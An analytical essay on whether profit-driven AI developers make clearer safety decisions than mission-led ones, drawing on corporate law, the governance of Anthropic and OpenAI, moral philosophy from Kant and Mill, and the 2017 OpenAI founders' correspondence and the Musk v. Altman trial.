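# Whether a profit motive makes AI developers' safety decisions morally clearer than a nonprofit mission

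## The argument and the kinds of organisation it compares

Companies that build advanced AI systems regularly face safety decisions, in which they trade risk to other people against speed, revenue or capability. A developer may have to choose whether to release a new model now or test it for another two months, or whether to hold back a feature that customers want but criminals could misuse. The law leaves much of this to the developer, so much depends on who decides inside the company and what they are trying to achieve. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and promised to work free of the need to earn a return. People have disagreed since then about whether that was a good foundation for safety decisions, or whether an ordinary business would make them in a way that outsiders could better understand and judge.

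Supporters of the profit motive argue that a business's motive is clear to everyone. If a company rushes a product out to make money, outsiders know why, and they can object, regulate or sue. If it holds a product back, they can look for the lawsuit or the loss of customers it hopes to avoid. Profit is also a number that auditors check. Benefit to humanity has no such measure, so leaders can present almost any decision as serving it, including one that suits their own wish to be first, famous or in charge. Supporters also argue that people who believe they are saving the world find it hard to notice when they have started to serve themselves. Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, has made a version of this argument.

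Opponents reply that a clear motive can still push people towards the wrong choice. The company collects the revenue from an early release, while strangers suffer much of the harm if the model is dangerous, so directors who look only at the company's accounts will take too much risk. A mission at least gives directors a reason, and sometimes a legal duty, to turn money down. On this view, the danger arises when safety and revenue conflict, because a profit motive commits directors in advance to choosing revenue. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that the real test of a company's public promises comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

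### The legal forms

American law offers developers more legal forms than just for-profit and nonprofit, and the leading developers have used that choice, though both sides of the argument tend to talk as if there were only two kinds. The forms differ in who owns the organisation, who picks its directors, where its surplus may go, and what fiduciary duty the directors owe. Fiduciary duty is the directors' legal duty to act for someone else's interest, or for a set purpose, rather than for their own interest.

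| Form | Who owns it | Who appoints the directors | What the directors owe, and to whom | Where surplus may go |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary corporation | Shareholders | Shareholders, by vote | Care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders | To shareholders, or back into the business |
| Public benefit corporation (PBC) | Shareholders | Shareholders, by vote | A balance between shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter | To shareholders, or back into the business |
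| Nonprofit | Nobody | Usually the sitting directors, sometimes members | Pursuit of the stated purpose, under the eye of the state attorney general | Only into the purpose |
| Company under a nonprofit's control | The nonprofit, often alongside investors | The nonprofit | Whatever the company's own form requires; the nonprofit's directors still owe pursuit of the purpose | To all shareholders by their shares; the nonprofit must spend its part on the purpose |

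A nonprofit may earn a lot of money, but it may not pay its surplus to owners or insiders. Economists call this ban the non-distribution constraint. A nonprofit can still pay the people who run it well, but nobody holds a share that rises in value when the organisation grows. Most American universities and many hospitals are nonprofits, and the economist Luigi Zingales, in Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose?* (2025), put the sector at roughly 4 percent of the economy.

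People disagree about how strictly an ordinary corporation's directors must pursue profit. Shareholder primacy is the view that directors should run a company for its shareholders' financial benefit, and it constrains them strongly when someone offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Gadinis thinks the directors would have breached their duties by refusing Musk's offer, even if they thought he was the wrong person to police a public forum, because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. Directors of a PBC could also have weighed the effect on the public.

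The law gives directors more freedom when the company is not being sold. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026), a law review article on the structures of OpenAI and Anthropic, calls the fear that shareholders will sue safety-minded directors largely overstated. Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, lets directors spend on safety whenever they can plausibly say it will pay in the long term, and its courts rarely second-guess them. The two accounts are compatible because directors can defend delaying a product by appealing to the long term, but that defence is weak against a cash offer for the company, since shareholders who sell have no long-term stake left to protect.

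The PBC form adds less freedom than its name suggests, and little compulsion. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the form permits directors to balance the public interest against shareholder value but does not make them accountable to anyone other than shareholders. Bethany McLean, Zingales's co-host in the Chicago Booth Review discussion, was uncomfortable with the form because it has neither the clear duty of a business nor the clear purpose of a charity. Rose Chan Loui, who heads a centre on nonprofit law at UCLA, answered that the public goal was "good PR". A few listed companies have taken the form, including the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the software firm Veeva Systems, but all are far smaller than the AI developers that use it.

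### Where the developers stand

Three of the leading developers are part of ordinary for-profit companies. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent, which Lévesque (2026) classes as a traditional for-profit corporation in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a study of AI companies' structures. Google DeepMind's mission, to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", is worded almost the same as its rivals' missions, but it is not part of the legal duties of Alphabet's directors. Meta is also an ordinary corporation, in which Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, holds most of the votes.

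xAI, the maker of the Grok models, has moved towards the ordinary form. Musk founded it in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, and it had dropped that status by May 2024. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and went public that June, raising $75 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a PBC with an unusual board. It went public in November 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the filing American companies make before selling shares to the public, gives its public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. To give that purpose some weight on the board, Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has up to five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Its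 current members include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The trust holds a single special share, which pays nothing but lets it elect certain directors. The number of those directors grew in steps after the trust's creation, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains. They are mission directors, whose job is to protect a company's public purpose. Mission directors answer to no investor and may own little or no stock.

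According to the filing, the trust's directors make up a majority of the board, but that majority looks weaker in Ortutay's count of the seats. The trust elects three of the seven directors by itself. Shareholders elect another three, and the seven co-founders decide those elections because a second special share gives them 50.1 percent of the vote. The trust nominates the seventh director, but can neither appoint nor remove them without the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

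Ordinary investors have much less control than the founders or the trust. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that public shareholders can never together hold more than 49.9 percent of the vote, however many shares they buy. Amazon and Google, two of the company's largest backers, hold mostly non-voting stock. The founders' share of the vote lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven in their joint holding company. The trust's share has no end date, so its weight should increase as founders leave.

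### OpenAI's three structures

OpenAI has moved furthest from its original form. It began in 2015 as a charity with no owners, funded by donations. The founders chose this structure partly on principle, but Chan Loui said in the Chicago Booth Review discussion that they also had a practical reason, because they needed scarce researchers and could not match the salaries at Google and Microsoft. Nine of the ten researchers who received offers reportedly accepted, drawn by the idea of working for the good of all.

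Because donations did not cover its computing costs, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, moved its research and product staff there, and began to offer equity to investors and employees. The nonprofit kept voting control, and everyone who took equity had to accept terms that put the mission first. The arrangement was called "capped profit" because it limited returns. The earliest investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. If one of them had invested $10 million and the stake had earned $3 billion, the investor would have received $1 billion and the nonprofit $2 billion.

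Zingales thought the cap was so high that it was close to no cap at all. Weiss has deeper doubts about the idea, because large technology companies often invest in AI startups to get early access to the technology or to gain a customer for their cloud services, and a limit on dividends doesn't restrain those aims. A cap may even discourage caution. Strict safety standards can cost money now and raise a company's value much later, so an investor who will see little of that later value has less reason to pay for them.

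In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit used its formal control to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but had to take him back within days. A new board then sought a corporate structure that would attract more capital. Its first plan would have moved control of the business away from the nonprofit, and in April 2025 a group of researchers, lawyers and Nobel laureates publicly asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to block it. The restructuring that OpenAI completed in October 2025, on conditions the two attorneys general had negotiated, left the nonprofit in control.

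The business is now OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit above it is the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* states that both have the same mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, benefits all of humanity. Investors' returns are no longer capped, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public*. OpenAI's own description, copied on Longterm Wiki, says that the Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, whose campaigners had opposed the first plan, confirms the power to appoint but says that the Foundation shares the power to remove directors. It also says that the Foundation can halt the release of a model. Altman, who runs the company, was also on the Foundation's board when the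 new structure took effect.

The Foundation does all this with a minority of the shares. At the restructuring it held about 26 percent and Microsoft about 27 percent. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the Foundation's first tax filing since then, which The New York Times obtained. At the end of 2025 the Foundation had equity worth about $140.2 billion and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares. That makes it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, and the value has almost certainly risen since. It began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. Nearly all its wealth is therefore in the one company whose releases it can stop. Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026) reports that Altman has put off a stock market listing until 2027, so OpenAI remains private.

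### A difference of degree

None of these developers is a pure nonprofit any longer, and all of them can pay profits to investors. The comparison is therefore about how much formal power each company gives to people whose job is to put something other than profit first. Anthropic and OpenAI give such people a good deal of power on paper, though in different ways, while Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have nothing comparable. Lévesque doubts that even this formal power matters much, and argues that all the companies "ultimately move to the beat of the market" because none can pay for computing power without investors.

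"Profit motive" can mean a company's legal form, pressure from investors, or what a particular person wants. In the legal sense, it means only that a company may distribute a surplus, whether or not it has one. Anthropic, for example, is a for-profit company that reported an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026.

The pressure investors can put on an organisation depends only loosely on its legal form. Weiss points out that whoever supplies the money or computing power can sway a board without holding a seat on it, and a nonprofit's board may give way if it thinks the organisation would otherwise fail. Meanwhile, a founder with most of the votes can ignore shareholders for years, even at an ordinary corporation, as Zuckerberg can at Meta.

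The personal motives of the people in charge are even harder to infer from a charter. Anthropic's co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which suggests that money is not their main aim. Their special share pays no dividend, and according to Lichtenberg, it would let them keep their controlling vote even if they gave away 98 percent of their stock.

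## What it means for a decision to be morally clear

People who call a profit-seeking company's decisions morally clearer may mean that its directors are honest with themselves, that outsiders can see why the company acted, that the directors have a firm standard to decide by, or that somebody can punish them for deciding badly. Open's *mission confusion*, a short magazine column about OpenAI's structure, makes all four claims. It argues that chasing profit leaves "no scope for doublethink", shows everyone connected with a business where they stand, makes efficiency the only thing that matters, and exposes the business to swift punishment by the market. Any one of these claims could be true while the others are false.

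### Four senses of clarity

A *readable motive* is one that outsiders can identify and use to predict what a decision-maker will do. A decision can have a readable motive and still be unclear in every other sense. For example, a founder might crave fame so plainly that everyone correctly expects him to rush out a product whenever a rival is about to announce one. But he denies the craving to himself, and it doesn't help him choose between two equally eye-catching products. If he also holds most of the votes and no law covers his products, nobody can hold him accountable for his decisions.

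*Honest self-assessment* is decision-makers' ability to see their own reasons and risks without making excuses. A scientist who works alone and in secret might admit to herself that she wants a prize as much as a cure, and that her experiment could hurt people. She may still have no standard for weighing the cure against the danger. Since nobody else knows about the work, nobody can tell what her motive is or hold her accountable.

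A *definite criterion* is a standard that determines which option to choose, given the facts. Suppose a committee releases AI models that score below 20 on a test of dangerous abilities and withholds the rest. The members have never asked whether they picked 20 because most of their models would pass. Outsiders can't tell what the committee is trying to achieve, and it answers to no one. Its criterion is still definite, because the score settles each decision, but it may be a bad one.

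*Accountability* is a relation in which one party must answer to another for a stated matter and can be sanctioned. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, breaks a very similar definition into seven conditions. There must be an actor and a forum, the person or body that hears the account, such as a court or a parliament. The actor must be under an obligation, the obligation must be to explain and justify, and it must concern the actor's own conduct. The forum must be able to ask questions and to pass judgement, and the actor must face possible consequences, which can be informal, such as public disgrace, or take the form of a veto. Bovens does not count openness alone as accountability, because a company can publish a lot of information without having to answer to anyone in particular.

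Lévesque quotes, for example, the promise in OpenAI's charter that the company's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Humanity can't summon, question or dismiss the directors, so the promise makes them accountable only if a body such as a state attorney general can enforce it. The "stated matter" for which directors are accountable is just as important, because they may have to answer to shareholders for profits but to nobody for safety.

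Accountability can also exist without the other kinds of clarity. The head of a public agency may have to justify every decision to a parliamentary committee that can dismiss her, while the law requires only that she serve "the public interest". Her reasons may still be hard to make out, and she may be wrongly certain that she is fair.

### The shopkeeper and the rescuer

A decision can be clear in any of these senses without being right. Moral philosophers have long distinguished whether an act is right from why someone does it, and two of their examples apply well to a cautious AI developer.

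In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785, often called the *Groundwork*), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fixed price, so that a child can buy from him as safely as anyone else. The shopkeeper fulfills his duty not to overcharge, but he does so because honest dealing is good for trade. Kant concludes that the customers get honest service but that the act has no moral worth, because an act has moral worth only if it is done from duty, meaning because it is right.

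Kant also thinks a motive like the shopkeeper's is easy to detect. The shopkeeper has no special fondness for his customers, so if he isn't honest on principle, he must be honest for gain. People who enjoy helping others are much harder to judge, since either pleasure or principle could lead them to help. This is close to the claim that profit is the easier motive to identify, but Kant does not think better of the shopkeeper because his motive is easy to detect. He thinks kind people deserve praise and encouragement, but not full esteem if they help only because they like it.

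The English philosopher John Stuart Mill reached a similar conclusion from utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effect on the happiness of everyone concerned. In "What Utilitarianism Is", the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), he argues that someone who saves another person from drowning does right, whether they act from duty or in the hope of payment. In his view, the motive has nothing to do with the morality of the act, but "much with the worth of the agent".

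Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* that saving someone from drowning is right whether the rescuer acts from duty or hopes to be paid. A clergyman, J. Llewellyn Davies, objected with the case of a tyrant who pulls his enemy out of the sea in order to torture him. Mill replied in a footnote that Davies had confused motive, the feeling that makes a person want to act, with intention, which is what the person means to do. The tyrant means to torture his enemy, and the rescue is only the first step, so his act is different from the paid rescuer's. Similarly, a developer that postpones a model to fix a flaw does the same thing whether it fears lawsuits or cares about victims. It does something different if it postpones the release so that it can first use the model to break into a rival's computers.

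Arpaly shows in *Moral Worth* that Kant and Mill can both accept that a self-interested person did the right thing and that the motive affects how much credit the person deserves. The two are therefore less opposed on this subject than teachers often suggest.

If a developer delays a model only because its lawyers fear a lawsuit, and the delay protects people, Kant and Mill could both call the decision right. Kant would give the developer no moral credit for it. Mill would add that motives matter because they reveal something about a person's habits, and so about what the person is likely to do next. This developer will probably release the model once the threat of lawsuits goes away, perhaps because a legislature has granted developers immunity or because victims could never trace the harm to its source.

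The philosopher Barbara Herman sees the same weakness in the shopkeeper. According to *What is the Motive of Duty?* (2023), Pomona College course notes on a paper by Herman, his motive doesn't reliably produce right acts, since he would cheat if he could get away with it. Arpaly thinks this unreliability is only part of the trouble. Even if an invisible hand made the pursuit of profit lead to right acts every time, the shopkeeper would deserve no credit, because he would still be ignoring the reasons that make fair pricing right. This disagreement matters to anyone deciding whether to admire a developer. People whom a bad release could injure have more reason to care about Herman's point about reliability, because a greedy developer that reliably delays dangerous models protects them as well as a conscientious one.

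On Herman's account, people can also act morally while seeking profit, because duty can limit their other motives, much as a wish to save money stops someone from buying a needlessly expensive car. A director can therefore want profit and still refuse any release that seems wrong. But outsiders usually can't see this limit until it costs the company money, so a director with a conscience may be harder to predict than a director without one.

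### Two developers and one release

Suppose two developers have each built the same model. Tally is a company whose directors want as much profit as possible, and Beacon is a nonprofit whose directors want to benefit humanity. The model has a flaw that criminals could exploit and that engineers could fix in two months. Waiting would cost either developer $200 million in sales. Releasing now carries a 2 percent chance of $20 billion in damage to strangers, an expected loss of $400 million. Each developer thinks courts would make it pay a tenth of any damage, or $40 million on average. Customers can easily manage without the model for two months, so waiting is the right choice.

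Tally goes ahead with the release, as expected. Its profit criterion gives a definite answer because $200 million in sales is more than a $40 million legal bill. Its directors may have admitted to one another that strangers would bear most of the risk, or they may have reassured themselves that a rival would have released anyway. They could do either while seeking profit. Shareholders can dismiss them, but are more likely to do so for losing money than for endangering the public.

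Now suppose no rival is close behind, so waiting would cost Tally only $20 million. The legal bill is now larger than that, so Tally delays. It has done the right thing for the shopkeeper's reason. Its motive is as easy to read as before, and its directors are as frank or as evasive, use the same criterion and answer to the same people. The decision has gone from wrong to right only because waiting costs less.

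Beacon's directors might also release, explaining that the world is safer when a careful developer stays ahead of careless ones. They may believe this, or they may want to be first. Outsiders can't easily tell which motive is at work, and Kant doubted that people can be sure even of their own motives, since self-love can pass for duty under the strictest self-examination. The aim of benefiting humanity does not by itself settle how to weigh a 2 percent chance of disaster against a two-month lead. If an attorney general asked whether the directors had pursued their purpose, they could give the same explanation.

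If Beacon delays, it does the right thing, but its motive may be no easier to identify. Its directors may care about the strangers, or they may enjoy being known as the responsible ones. Arpaly describes a similar case from Flaubert's *Madame Bovary*. After an unhappy affair, Emma Bovary sews clothes for the poor and sends firewood to women in childbirth, but she loses interest in orphans when her next lover appears. Arpaly suggests that Emma was in love with "the romance of morality". A board with the same motive would be cautious for as long as caution brought it admiration.

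Beacon could make its decisions clearer without seeking profit. Its directors could publish a limit on the risk they will accept and give an outside body the power to veto any release that exceeds that limit. They would then have a more definite criterion and would answer to that body. Tally's decisions could become less clear if a founder with most of the votes began to care more about beating a rival than about earnings.

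### Decisions that are clear and wrong

Tally's harmful release could be clear in all four senses and still be wrong. Suppose the directors publish their figures, admit that strangers will bear nine-tenths of any damage, and write that they are going ahead for the money. They put the plan to the shareholders, who have the power to dismiss them, and who question them closely before voting in favour. Outsiders can see the motive, the directors have made no excuses, the criterion is definite, and a forum with real power has judged them. But the people in danger had no vote, and even if they could sue afterwards, the directors would have been wrong to endanger them.

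Kant says self-control and calm deliberation can help a good person but are not good in themselves, because "the coolness of a villain" makes the villain both more dangerous and more abominable. Moral clarity is similar, since directors who put a price on strangers' injuries and carry on are, if anything, worse than directors who honestly missed the danger.

A decision can also be right but unclear, even to the person who makes it. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong by helping to steal someone's property. He resolves to turn Jim in, finds that he can't, and mistakenly blames his own weakness. Arpaly argues that on one reading Huck deserves praise, because he has come to see Jim as a person and acts on that without realising it.

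The feeling of clarity can itself be dangerous. Nguyen argues in *The seductions of clarity* that because people can't investigate everything, they often treat the feeling that a matter is clear as a signal to stop thinking about it. Numbers produce this feeling easily because they are simple to compare and explain. Nguyen once worked at a university where staff entered students' test scores into a database, which automatically turned them into evidence that the department and the university were living up to their official values. The chain of figures felt satisfyingly orderly, but good scores didn't guarantee a good education.

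Nguyen presents the idea as a plausible hypothesis about institutional measures in general, not profit specifically. But profit is also a simple number that people can compare and explain. Once a Tally director has compared $200 million with $40 million, the question may feel settled before anyone asks who will bear the other $360 million. In that case, having a definite criterion has made honest self-assessment harder.

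### The argument in premises

With the four senses separated, the case for profit looks like this:

1. Directors of a for-profit developer make safety decisions mainly to increase its profit, while directors of a mission-led nonprofit make them in the name of a broad public good.
2. Outsiders can identify the profit motive, and predict decisions from it, more easily than they can with whatever moves the leaders of such a nonprofit.
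3. People who openly seek profit see their own reasons and risks more honestly than people who believe they are serving humanity.
4. Profit is a more definite criterion for safety decisions than benefit to humanity.
5. Outsiders can hold the directors of a for-profit developer to account for safety decisions more effectively than the directors of a nonprofit.
6. A safety decision is morally clearer if it does better in all four of these respects.
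7. Therefore profit makes safety decisions morally clearer.

The conclusion follows if all six premises are true. If the nonprofit does better in even one of the four respects, supporters of profit must either show that the other three matter more or settle for a narrower claim, such as that a profit motive is easier to interpret. The four respects can't be added up on a common scale.

Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, gives a reason to doubt the first premise. He argues that the rivalry between the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI is about much more than money, which they all already have. In his account, each sincerely believes the world would be best served if their own company won the race to very powerful AI. If Cowen is right, a for-profit developer's leaders may have the same grand motives as a nonprofit's, and we would learn little about them by showing that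 profit is a clear motive.

Mill would have disputed the fourth premise. He granted that the happiness of all is not always an easy standard to apply, but he thought it gave people a "tangible and intelligible" way to settle moral disagreements. On the fifth premise, the market punishment that Open's columnist has in mind holds companies accountable for waste, but a company can be efficient and still make dangerous products.

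Even a sound argument for the seventh line would leave open whether profit makes decisions safer or better. Each of those conclusions needs a premise of its own:

- **For "therefore safer":** developers whose safety decisions are morally clearer expose other people to less harm.
- **For "therefore better":** morally clearer safety decisions are more often right, all things considered.

A safe decision can differ from a morally right one, because a developer that never released anything would be very safe but might withhold a medical tool that many patients needed.

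Supporters can defend the premise about safety by pointing out that outsiders can more easily stop a bad decision if they can predict it. How much this helps depends on how many bad decisions developers plan. Suppose that mission-led developers plan 20 harmful releases and that outsiders, who struggle to follow their reasoning, stop a quarter of them, so 15 go ahead. Suppose also that profit-seeking developers plan 40, because most of the harm falls on strangers and does not appear in the developers' accounts, and that outsiders stop half, so 20 go ahead. The profit-seekers are then more dangerous even though their decisions are clearer, and outsiders would have to stop more than 25 of the 40 to make them the safer group. But if the profit-seekers planned only 24 harmful releases, stopping half would leave 12, and they would be safer than the mission-led developers.

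## Whether profit is an easier motive to read than ambition

The case for profit depends on people who want money being easier for outsiders to predict than people who want power, glory or a place in history. European writers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries used this idea to defend commerce when many educated people still looked down on merchants.

### Why writers came to trust greed

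The economist Albert Hirschman told the history of the idea in *The Passions and the Interests* (1977). By the seventeenth century, many thinkers had lost faith that religion or philosophy could restrain rulers who craved glory or revenge. Some proposed using one passion to restrain the others, and they increasingly chose the love of money. They began to call it "interest", which sounded better than "avarice".

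Early defenders of commerce thought interest was steadier than the other passions. An insulted prince might start a war and regret it within days, but a merchant goes on wanting more money. Moralists had always condemned greed because nothing satisfies it. Hirschman noticed that this now counted in its favour, since a desire that is never satisfied is also unlikely to change. Greed is also common. The philosopher David Hume wrote that the desire for gain operates "at all times, in all places, and upon all persons", so an observer can predict what people will do for money without knowing much about them.

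A popular English maxim of the 1650s held that "interest will not lie", meaning that if you knew what someone stood to gain, you could work out what they would do, even if you believed nothing they told you. This is very close to the modern claim that profit is an easy motive to read. The pamphleteer Marchamont Nedham, who took the maxim as a title, added that it works only for prudent people, because those who misjudge their own interest are as hard to predict as anyone else.

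Adam Smith, whom supporters of profit often quote, argued in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that merchants who seek only their own gain frequently serve society better than they would if they meant to. He had never seen much good come from people who "affected to trade for the public good". This is a claim about results, and it would hold even if nobody could tell what a merchant wanted. Smith also saw the profit motive as a reason to watch merchants carefully. He thought their interests always differ in some respects from the public's, and he advised lawmakers to treat any proposal from them with deep suspicion.

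John Maynard Keynes made a more psychological argument in the last chapter of *The General Theory* (1936). He thought that the chance to get rich diverts dangerous drives into fairly harmless channels, and that people without this outlet may turn to cruelty or a reckless pursuit of power. He preferred that a man "tyrannise over his bank balance than over his fellow-citizens". He admitted that wealth is only sometimes a substitute for power and can also be a route to it, and he thought much smaller fortunes would divert these drives just as well.

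Keynes's argument fits AI developers badly because they don't have to choose between money and power. Building the world's most capable model may make a founder rich and also give them a great deal of power over other people.

Hirschman also described a fear, held by Adam Ferguson and Alexis de Tocqueville, that citizens absorbed in their private fortunes would let an ambitious man take control of the state as long as he kept order and left them free to do business. Such citizens are easy to manage because they are predictable. Something similar nearly happened at OpenAI in 2017.

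### Thompson's worry about Altman

Thompson gave the best-known version of the argument about AI in *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain*, published on Stratechery in November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. In a paragraph he had cut from an earlier article and quoted in this one, he wrote that making money and answering to shareholders "holds the more messianic impulses in check". He would have been happier if OpenAI's leaders had wanted to sell shares to the public and retire to a yacht. Altman's lack of equity in OpenAI made Thompson "more nervous than relieved".

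Investors had similar worries. A founder with a large stake loses money if the company fails, so outsiders know at least one outcome the founder wants to avoid. In 2024, news outlets reported that OpenAI might give Altman a 7 percent stake worth about $10 billion, which Altman called "ludicrous". Matt Levine, a financial columnist quoted in *Sam Altman’s Business Negging*, guessed that the idea had come from the investors, who expect a founder to own stock "to align incentives". A source told Fortune (2024) that investors were pushing for it, and that Altman replied that people who didn't understand his intrinsic motivation to reach helpful AGI sooner shouldn't be investing.

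Altman has been fairly open about what he gets out of the job. In *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI*, Robison (2023) reports him saying that he had "enough money" but still got "a lot of selfish benefit" from running the company, including having an impact, being in the room for interesting conversations and leading an interesting life. Paul Graham, his mentor, had given The New York Times two explanations for why Altman would work on something that wouldn't make him richer: many people do so once they have enough money, and "he likes power".

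Altman also told the audience that he had considered taking a single share so he would never have to answer the question again. One share would not have changed his motives, but it might have satisfied people who wanted a familiar explanation. A financial stake can therefore make leaders look easier to understand even when outsiders learn little from it about what drives them.

Thompson had originally worried that Altman was too free, because nothing forced him to make money and he had no financial stake in the outcome. His article also acknowledges that "those same factors" led to Altman's dismissal, which weakens that worry. The board had no duty to make money, so it could dismiss a successful chief executive it no longer trusted, and Altman had no shares he could use to outvote it. Staff and investors soon forced the board to take him back, but a founder with most of the votes would never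 have been in danger.

Thompson still concluded that a for-profit corporation is the right way to organise a company, but his main reason was now that OpenAI's structure made it an unreliable business partner for Microsoft, which had built OpenAI's technology into many of its products. That is a good reason for Microsoft to prefer an ordinary company, but it has little to do with whether the public can understand a leader's motives. He also continued to worry about executives who want to control powerful technology without "skin in the game".

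Altman's finances were slightly more complicated than "no equity" suggests. Bloomberg Law's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he testified in 2026 that he had an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, the startup investor he once ran. He had called that interest "immaterial" in 2023.

### What the founders wrote in 2017

Outsiders rarely see how founders talk about money and power in private, but lawsuits have made a good deal of OpenAI's early correspondence public. In 2017, its founders realised they would need billions of dollars for computing power and spent several weeks negotiating over a for-profit company. OpenAI (2024) published many of the emails while Musk was suing it, choosing ones that helped its case. Musk's lawyers later did the same with the private journal of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president. Because each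 side picked out the worst evidence about the other, the documents are better evidence of what the founders could want than of what they usually wanted.

In an April 2016 email reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Musk explained that he had created OpenAI because he wanted AI's power to be widely distributed and "not controlled by any one company or person". By September 2017 he was asking for between 50 and 60 percent of the new company's equity and the job of chief executive. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He expected the board to grow to about 16 people, of whom he would appoint four.

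According to OpenAI, Musk also said on a call that he didn't care about equity for himself but needed $80 billion to build a city on Mars. If so, outsiders who knew only that he wanted a fortune would not have known why he wanted it.

On September 20, Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. They told Musk that his plan could give him "unilateral absolute control" over AGI. Musk had said he did not want such control, but the negotiation had convinced them that it mattered a great deal to him. He had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job.

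Sutskever and Brockman found Altman even harder to understand. They wrote that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement because "we don't understand your cost function". A cost function is the quantity that a machine learning model is trained to minimise, so they meant that they didn't know what he was aiming for. They asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and complained that his stated reasons kept changing. They also asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They had worked with Altman for almost two years, so if they couldn't identify his motive, outsiders had little chance. This is the strongest evidence in the correspondence that ambition is hard to read.

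Brockman and Sutskever also criticised themselves. They admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had driven their decisions, and that this was why they had not challenged Musk over control. "We thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?" they wrote. Local News Matters reports that under one proposal each of them would have received 11 percent and Musk a bare majority. Their interest in money was predictable, and it almost led them to hand control of the company to one man, a danger Ferguson and Tocqueville would have recognised.

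In a journal entry that Fortune (2026) dates to September 2017, Brockman described the moment as the only chance to "get out from Elon" and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would destroy both the founders' ability to choose and "the economics". He seems to have wanted both wealth and freedom from Musk, and the entry doesn't show which mattered more.

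Nobody outside could have known any of this at the time, because OpenAI was a nonprofit and Brockman was writing for himself. OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, but the public learned only in May 2026, when Brockman testified, that his stake was worth almost $30 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) describes him as one of the company's largest individual shareholders. The delay weakens an argument that supporters of profit could make, that a for-profit company would at least have put his financial interest on record. Companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose their leaders' large holdings, while private companies usually don't. Disclosure rules are what let outsiders see a leader's financial interest, and lawmakers could apply similar rules to nonprofits and private companies.

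The 2017 dispute also shows that ambition can be predictable once people know what someone wants. Musk's wish for control explains his behaviour better than a wish for money does. When the others rejected his terms, he said he would stop funding what he called a startup. He left the board in February 2018. According to OpenAI, he later declined several offers of equity in its for-profit arm, which someone who wanted only to get richer would probably have accepted.

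Motives are much easier to tell apart when they lead to different decisions. A founder who wants money and a founder who wants fame will both hurry to release an impressive new model, so the release reveals very little about their motives. They are more likely to differ over a dull but profitable contract, or over an offer to buy the company and put someone else in charge. The fight over OpenAI's structure was informative because Musk, Brockman and Sutskever had to decide how much control they would trade for money. Developers seldom face that choice in ordinary release decisions.

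### Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. He accused the two men of betraying a charity and enriching themselves. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that he sought up to $134 billion in damages and asked the court to remove both men from their posts and reverse OpenAI's restructuring.

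Both sides spent much of the three-week trial arguing about motives. Musk told jurors that the case was simple because "it's not OK to steal a charity", according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). His lawyer asked Brockman why he hadn't given most of his fortune to OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI replied that Musk was suing because he had failed to get control of the company and wanted to help xAI. Sutskever testified that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me", as Fortune (2026) reported. Altman, who like Musk had tried to become chief executive in the early years, said the founders had not wanted any one person to control AGI, however good that person's intentions.

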